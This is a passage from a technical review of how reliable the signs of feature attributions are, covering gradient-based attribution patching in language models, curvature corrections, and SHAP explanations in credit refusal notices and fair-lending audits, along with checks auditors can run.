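Guo and colleagues also added features instead of removing them. When they added a feature at its highest observed strength, the estimate nearly always had the right sign. At five times that strength, the measured effect per unit usually differed from the estimate by more than half, as expected if curvature grows faster than the estimate.

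Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar rate in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, in a setting relevant to oversight. They tested whether a cue in the prompt influenced a model's answer while the written reasoning stayed fixed. They patched part of the difference the cue made inside the model, and the gradient predicted the sign of the patch's effect in 73 of 82 cases (89%). With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 80% and 94%. They ran this analysis after their original test, which required a positive average effect, had failed. They also warn that patching a few positions may not have the same effect as changing the whole prompt, so even a correctly predicted sign may not hold for the cue itself.

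Estimates for larger parts of a model can be very accurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimated the effect of replacing a model's whole internal state at one point. The median error was between 0.05% and 3.8% of the true effect, depending on the model, which is much too small to flip a sign. On test sets that mirror each patch with its reverse, taking the gradient halfway through the patch should, in theory, halve the error and reverse its sign. The errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases. In those cases the true effect lay between the two estimates, so if both estimates had the same sign, the true effect had that sign too. These counts leave out Gemma-2-9B, where the approximation was less accurate because the model's last step compresses large logits.

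Other studies report correlations, which can hide sign errors among small effects. For the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found an ordinary correlation of 0.983 between gradient estimates and exact effects, but a rank correlation of 0.60. A few large effects can dominate the ordinary correlation, whereas the rank correlation gives every head equal weight. The estimates also identified 90% to 95% of the most important heads. An overseer could therefore trust the list of important heads and still have reason to doubt the order, and perhaps the signs, of the rest.

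Gradient estimates that are accurate in one model may not be accurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the estimates with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the estimates failed to capture the size of the effects.

All these gradients come from the model's own output, whereas a gradient taken through a probe reflects the probe. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, the SHAP scores of a linear probe on GPT-2 features had a correlation of −0.05 with the signed effects of adding those features to the model. The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.41. Averaging probably explains much of this gap. A linear model's SHAP scores change sign at the feature's mean, so they nearly cancel over many sentences, and the sign that remains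 depends largely on which sentences were in each sample.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

An early comparison by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, was less encouraging. They compared estimates with exact effects for the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But together, these figures imply that the estimates and the exact effects had almost the same spread, so the low slope mostly reflects a weak correlation rather than a general doubling.

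Kramár and colleagues traced many bad estimates to two causes. The first is saturated attention. To attend to an earlier token, a head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. If only one key changes, that token's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the token's attention score relative to the other tokens' scores. The curve is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a patch lowers $s$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −0.02.

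For a single query, this makes the estimate too small but doesn't change its sign, because the curve never changes direction. But many positions can attend to the same key. Suppose the patch raises the weight at a second position by 0.10, where the gradient is accurate, and the answer's score rises one-for-one with both weights. The true effect is then −0.78, but the estimate is +0.08. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

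The second cause is cancellation between paths. Suppose a component raises the answer's score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, as can happen with self-repair. The true effect is +0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect path by 15%, the estimate is $1.0 - 1.035 = -0.035$, which has the wrong sign. Of the three neurons that attribution patching missed most badly and a correction then recovered, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

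That correction, called GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimate each time and averages the absolute values. This prevents cancelling paths from hiding an important component, but it also discards the sign of the effect. Kramár and colleagues chose to ignore the sign because they wanted to find large effects in either direction. They recommend checking the highest-ranked components with exact patching, which also gives an overseer the signs for those components.

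### Flagging estimates that curvature could change

Zhang and Wang propose a way to tell which estimates need checking. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

Despite the score's name, a high value means an unreliable estimate. Components that score at least 0.3 are flagged, but without a remainder, a sign can flip only if the score is above 1. The cases below all start from an estimate of +0.2.

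| Curvature term | Remainder | True effect | Reliability score | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 2.5 | flips |
| +0.5 | 0 | +0.7 | 2.5 | stays |
| −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.5 | stays |
| −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.5 | flips |

The score leaves out the direction of the curvature term, so it can't distinguish the first two cases. The last case shows that the estimate can still have the wrong sign when the score is below 1. But for a component that scores below 0.3, the remainder would have to exceed 70% of the estimate to flip the sign.

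At the 0.3 threshold, Zhang and Wang flagged the estimates for 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B as doubtful. Correcting only these components lowered the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively. Zhang and Wang did not count sign flips.

Another of its experiments gives an upper bound on sign errors. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40%. Of the flagged components, 36% had errors above 50%, and the flags caught 89% of all such errors, so about 16% of the sample had errors that large. A flipped sign always means an error above 100%, whether measured against the estimate or the true effect. At most about 16% of the signs in this sample were therefore wrong, and the real share was probably lower.

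One head in GPT-2 had a high reliability score, 1.32, without an apparent sign flip. In the "Ann and Tom" task, its exact effect was 0.765, but attribution patching gave 0.174, which moved it from 7th place to 27th. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404, leaving a remainder of 0.361, which is larger than the curvature term itself. All the reported values are positive, but they may be averages of absolute values, as in the accompanying ranking table, and such averages couldn't reveal a sign flip on a single prompt.

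A curvature correction has to account for the whole network after the component. An earlier idea was to correct a neuron's estimate using only the curvature of its own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

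Computing the full curvature term takes one extra backward pass. Adding it to the estimate cut the typical error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after that function, the error fell by only 2% to 7%, because the estimates were already good. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched before the function and 4% for neurons patched after it, so a researcher can avoid much of the problem by patching after the function.

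The correction can also overshoot. On the "Ann and Tom" task in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47% of the range of exact effects. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one lowered the error to 18%.

On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, the five-step version still had an error of 40.7%. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time along the same path, had an error of 40.6%, although Zhang and Wang note that this method should recover the exact effect. Because the two methods agree so closely, curvature is unlikely to explain the remaining error. The estimates and the exact measurements may have used slightly different patches. Until someone finds the cause, a small curvature term is weak evidence that the estimated sign is correct on tasks like this one.

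### Corrections from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the errors in some components' estimates to correct the estimates for others. Within one prompt, the errors often share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's neurons had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

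Their method exactly measures the effects of 256 neurons per layer. Of these, 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates, and the other 64 are chosen to represent the whole layer, from the smallest estimates to the largest. The method adds the median error of those 64 to every estimate it hasn't checked. The table shows how much this lowered the average error, compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

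| Model | "Ann and Tom" task | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The median error must come from a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

A smaller average error doesn't guarantee more correct signs. Suppose the median error is −0.05 and two neurons each have an estimate of +0.02. Adding the median error changes both estimates to −0.03. If the true effects are −0.04 and +0.01, this correction fixes the first sign and breaks the second, although the total error falls from 0.07 to 0.05. An overseer should therefore treat the sign of an effect as unknown if its estimate is smaller in magnitude than the correction, until someone measures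 the effect directly.

Errors also recur across prompts of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues split 50 prompts into halves and found that the errors for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had correlations of 0.57 to 0.81 between the two halves. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove such errors. In the averaged effects, 90% to 98% of the total error had the same sign.

Since these errors are predictable, a researcher can measure a head's error on a few prompts and use it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones. For factual completion, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B had been measured, and the rest kept their original estimates.

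On the "Ann and Tom" task, the same procedure made the averages for Qwen2.5-7B 52% worse. A correction improves a head's average only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. The procedure measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the errors on those prompts were unrepresentative. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid that bias, but with the same budget it would leave fewer measurements for the heads that matter most.

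## How overseers use signs and how a sign can be checked

An exact measurement gives an overseer the right sign only for the effect of a particular change on a particular model. Many people who read signed attributions are asking a different question, often about customers or borrowers, and take the sign as the answer.

### What readers infer from signs

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, by Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, reviews 150 business research papers from 2018 to 2024 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from the explanation, and another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. The reported percentages imply that researchers drew these conclusions in about 44% of the 109 papers from leading journals, compared with 37% of the other 41.

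One typical paper stated that positive SHAP values indicate a "facilitative effect" on the outcome and negative values a "suppressive effect". Another recommended choosing features with a positive average SHAP value because they have positive effects. That advice fails even for a linear model, where each feature's SHAP values average zero over the reference data, so a positive average only shows that the explained cases differ from the reference cases. The 42% also includes claims about which features matter most, so it isn't the rate at which signs are misread.

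Ragodos and colleagues illustrate the danger with simulated loan data and an applicant called John. SHAP gave "married" a negative score, although marriage slightly raises the chance of approval in the formula that generated the data. John is married and only half the applicants are, so his value is above average and the score should have been positive. The true contribution was at most +0.1, so a small error in the network or in SHAP's sampling could have reversed the sign. John's record of late payments received the largest positive score, although late payments lower the chance of approval. That sign is correct for a contribution, because John had no late payments and the average applicant had 12.

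The survey shows what researchers wrote, not what readers understand. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations with domain experts in deployed tasks remain rare, and describe them as expensive and statistically weak. A useful experiment would be to show people a negative score for an applicant with a below-average income and ask whether a higher income would raise the output. Anyone who read the sign as a local effect would answer wrongly.

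### How a score becomes a reason for refusal

A lender that has to explain a refusal can compute each feature's contribution, pick the few that lowered the output most, and turn each into a standard phrase. Suppose a model adds 0.02 for every thousand of income and 0.1 for every year at the current address, and subtracts 0.03 for every percentage point of available credit in use. The table compares one refused applicant with the average applicant and with one who barely passed.

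| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Just passed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 45 | −0.30 | 25 | +0.10 |
| Years at address | 2 | 8 | −0.60 | 3 | −0.10 |
| Credit in use | 40% | 35% | −0.15 | 20% | −0.60 |

All six contributions are correct, but the main reason for refusal is length of residence in one comparison and credit use in the other. Income counts against the applicant in one comparison and in the applicant's favour in the other.

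In the United States, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to disclose the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, so a lender can't simply say that the applicant's credit score was too low. However, the commentary quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant moved in too recently. A lender can therefore leave out the direction of a factor's effect, which an applicant would need to act on the reason.

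These duties remain in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn much of the guidance on them. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices withdrawn in May 2025, including *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The agency then amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of them to refusal notices.

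The CFPB will no longer use disparate impact, the statistical analysis of whether a lending practice harms some groups more than others, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). In an audit, an overseer who can't rely on unequal outcomes needs more evidence about how the model treats a forbidden feature, and may turn to attributions for it. The change may not last, because two organisations filed a lawsuit against the agency's fair lending changes in October, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

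Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A list of data has no signs, but if the bank reruns the model after a correction, the customer can find out how much that entry mattered.

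Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure of "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that unstable feature rankings are such a circumstance. In its credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio each rank first in about half of 20 retrained models, so the stated reason for a refusal would depend on the random seed. This is a fair warning about notices that give a single reason, but the example uses average absolute SHAP values, whereas a refusal notice depends on one applicant's signed scores. Both features could count against the applicant in all 20 models, and a notice with several reasons could list both every time.

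Staff at bank regulators have similar doubts about rankings. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested SHAP, LIME and two other methods on simulated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise. They trained four types of model and compared each method's ranking of the features with the true one, repeating this 500 times. The rankings agreed almost perfectly when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, with a median correlation of only about 0.20, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement.

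The post is good evidence against trusting the order of reasons in a refusal notice, but it didn't test signs. With that much data, the signs could be far more reliable than the rankings. In a linear regression with 50,000 cases, two inputs correlated at 0.95, and noise of standard deviation 1, a true coefficient of 0.2 is 14 standard errors from zero.

### Three costly mistakes

An overseer who checks only average signed scores can clear a model that relies on a forbidden feature. Suppose 70% of applicants are married and a linear model subtracts 0.4 from its output for married applicants. SHAP gives each married applicant a score of $-0.4 \times (1 - 0.7) = -0.12$ for marriage and each single applicant $-0.4 \times (0 - 0.7) = +0.28$. A married applicant's score is less than a third of the penalty, and the average over all applicants is zero. The overseer could find the full penalty by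 taking the difference between the two groups' scores, which is 0.40.

The model may also rely on a forbidden feature indirectly, through other inputs. Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender wasn't an explicit input. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An attribution can't score a feature that isn't an input, so the auditor would see only the score for rent.

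Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model uses a feature when it doesn't. Conditional SHAP can lead to this mistake because it could give marriage a positive or negative score in a model that uses only household income. A bank that replaced the model in response would spend money without treating anyone more fairly.

An overseer or a lender can also recommend a change that makes the outcome worse. Suppose a model adds $0.1n(8-n)$ for an applicant with $n$ credit accounts, which is highest at four accounts. An applicant with two accounts gets 1.2, compared with 1.6 for someone with four, so the contribution is −0.4. The refusal notice lists "number of credit accounts". If the applicant takes this to mean they have too many and closes one, the amount falls from 1.2 to 0.7. Opening one would have raised it to 1.5.

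### A check for each question

How to check a sign depends on what the overseer wants it to mean. Reading it as the sign of a contribution is the easiest to check, because the auditor only has to recompute the contribution with the stated baseline. Checking the other readings requires evidence beyond the score.

| Question | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing this entry raise the output? | Vary the entry and rerun the model | Effects that appear only in combination; unrealistic inputs |
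| Do the feature and the outcome rise together in the data? | Compare outcomes directly in the records | Differences in the mix of cases |
| Would another model trained the same way have this sign? | Retrain with new seeds and new samples | Errors that all the models share |
| Would changing the feature change the real outcome? | Run an experiment or use causal knowledge | Causes that nobody measured |

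Varying a yes/no feature takes one extra run of the model per applicant. The auditor changes "married" to "single", leaves the rest of the file alone and compares the outputs. If the output stays the same for 300 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor can be about 95% confident that marriage matters for fewer than 1% of applicants, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05.

### How many runs a numerical feature needs

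A numerical feature needs more runs because the output might change in only part of the range. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee from SHAP scores, show that repeated runs can provide one. They consider models whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. The question is whether the output changes at all as the feature moves by up to $\delta$. The auditor picks $n$ random values in that range and runs the model on each. This test never accuses a model that ignores the feature, and it detects a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

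$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The formula works because the output can't jump. To reach a change of $\varepsilon$ and return, it has to move away for a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ and back for at least as far. It therefore differs from its original value over a stretch of at least $2\varepsilon/L$, which is a share $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of the range. (Bilodeau and colleagues' short description of the test counts only differences above $\varepsilon$. That would miss a change that peaks at exactly $\varepsilon$, so the calculation here counts any difference.)

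With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the share is 0.4. One run detects the change 40% of the time, and at least one of five runs detects it about 92% of the time ($1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$).

This assumes the output has room to return. If the output starts to change only near the end of the range, the stretch can be half as long, and five random runs detect it only 67% of the time. Evenly spaced values are better. In this example, testing the feature at one third, two thirds and the full distance always detects the change, because the gaps between these values are too short to contain it.

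The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90% sensitivity. If a random run has to land in the right 40% of the range for every feature at once, it succeeds with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500. Reaching 90% then takes about 22,000 runs, close to their figure. Testing the ten features separately takes only 50 runs, but it would miss a model whose output changes only when two of them change together.

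Even 20,000 runs may be fewer than the attribution itself requires. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP from 500 sampled sets of features and 100 reference cases, which can take 50,000 runs for one explanation. The main difficulty is that an auditor of a neural network seldom knows $L$. If the output can change more steeply than the auditor assumed, the test could miss a narrow change between the tested values.

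The test shows whether a feature matters but not its sign. To find the sign, the auditor can compare the average output after several upward moves with the average after several downward moves, as Bilodeau and colleagues did with 20 runs per feature. Someone advising an applicant should test the exact change the applicant would make. In the example with two credit accounts, two runs are enough to show that opening an account helps and closing one hurts.

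### Entries that don't change alone

Changing one entry can create an applicant whose details conflict. If an auditor changes "married" to "single" but leaves a spouse's income in the file, the training data probably contained few such cases. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. A developer can also exploit this weakness to conceal a model's behaviour.

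For example, the two retrained models take salary and monthly deposits as inputs. Increasing salary alone raises model A's output and lowers model B's. But salary and deposits usually rise together, and when both rise by one unit, each model's output rises by 0.4.

This supports Cickovic and Serafino's suggestion to group related features and report one explanation for each group. The combined sign is more stable and closer to what an applicant could change. They warn that forming meaningful groups is hard when a model has many correlated inputs.

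However, grouping features is risky in an audit for discrimination. In the earlier example of a suppressor, the bank's model had coefficients of 1.18 for household income and −0.82 for marriage. If an analyst grouped the two and raised both by one unit, the output would rise by 0.36, and the report would not show the penalty for marriage. An auditor should vary a forbidden feature alone, even if some of the resulting files are unusual, and then look for real pairs of applicants who differ in that feature and little else.

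Real changes can also have side effects that a rerun leaves out. In the example above, opening a credit account raised the output by 0.3. If applying for the account also adds a credit inquiry to the file, and the model subtracts 0.4 for each inquiry, the output falls by 0.1 overall. Advice to open an account would then be bad, even though 0.3 was the correct effect of the account alone. Before rerunning the model, the person giving advice should enter every change the action would make to the file.

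### Checks that need more than the model

To check an association in the data, an analyst can compare how often married and single borrowers repaid. This doesn't require a model, but the bank has repayment records only for applicants it approved. If it approved single applicants only when they had unusually high incomes, single borrowers could look safer in its records than single people are in general.

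Direct comparisons are also the best starting point when a forbidden feature isn't an input. An auditor who knows the applicants' gender can compare the model's outputs for men and women, first overall and then among applicants with similar incomes and debts. A remaining difference would justify a closer look at possible proxies, but it wouldn't prove that the model uses gender, because other inputs could differ between the groups for unrelated reasons.

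Retraining shows whether a sign depends on chance. If a feature's score has the same sign in 20 retrained models, the share of all possible retrained models with the opposite sign is probably below 14%, because with a share of 14%, all 20 would match only about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Agreement among retrained models is a weaker requirement than model consensus, which requires the same sign in every good model.

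*The Attribution Impossibility* offers a test for rankings that an analyst could adapt to signs. The analyst retrains the model 25 times and divides the average difference between two features' importance by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the ranking is considered unstable. To test a sign, the analyst would replace the average difference with one feature's average signed score. Passing this test would show only that the average is reliably different from zero. For example, a feature whose average score equals the standard deviation across models would pass with a result of 5, but if the scores are normally distributed, about 16% of the models would give it the opposite sign. This is another reason to report the share of models with each sign.

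To show that marriage makes people repay, an analyst needs an experiment or knowledge of what causes what, and no number of runs or retrained models can replace these. Even causal-context SHAP requires the causal graph as an input. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the world and testing them by other means. That seems right, and it means a lender who finds a surprising sign has reason to investigate it instead of publishing it as a finding.

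### What to report with an attribution

A reader can choose the right check only if the report states how the analyst computed the score. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attributions:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training and the exact output explained |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores were processed for display |
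| 3 | The baseline or reference distribution |
| 4 | How the method treats absent features, or how it perturbs the input |
| 5 | The path or sampling design |
| 6 | Which mathematical guarantees hold and which don't |
| 7 | The number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty |
| 8 | Whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are random |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability |
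| 10 | Known failures that could apply |

Several of these items can determine what a sign means. If the output is the probability of default instead of repayment, every sign reverses. The second item is whether the scores are signed at all, since an analyst may have taken absolute values before drawing the chart. On the third item, Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline could disagree on the sign for most features of the same input. Sarpong and Commey regard this disagreement as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

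The ninth item needs care because a measure of faithfulness can favour one reading of the sign. One measure allowed under this item, infidelity, multiplies each score by a change in the feature and compares the result with the actual change in the output. In the linear model $2x_1 - x_2$ from the beginning, the SHAP score for $x_1$ was −4. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, this calculation gives −0.4, but the output rises by 0.2. With small changes, infidelity therefore penalises a score that is correct as a contribution.

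A study could complete all ten items and still leave readers to guess whether a minus sign means that raising the feature would lower the output. Printing the local effect beside each contribution would make this clear. For the applicant who earns 30 thousand, the report would show an income contribution of −0.30 compared with the average applicant, and a change in the output of +0.02 for each extra thousand.
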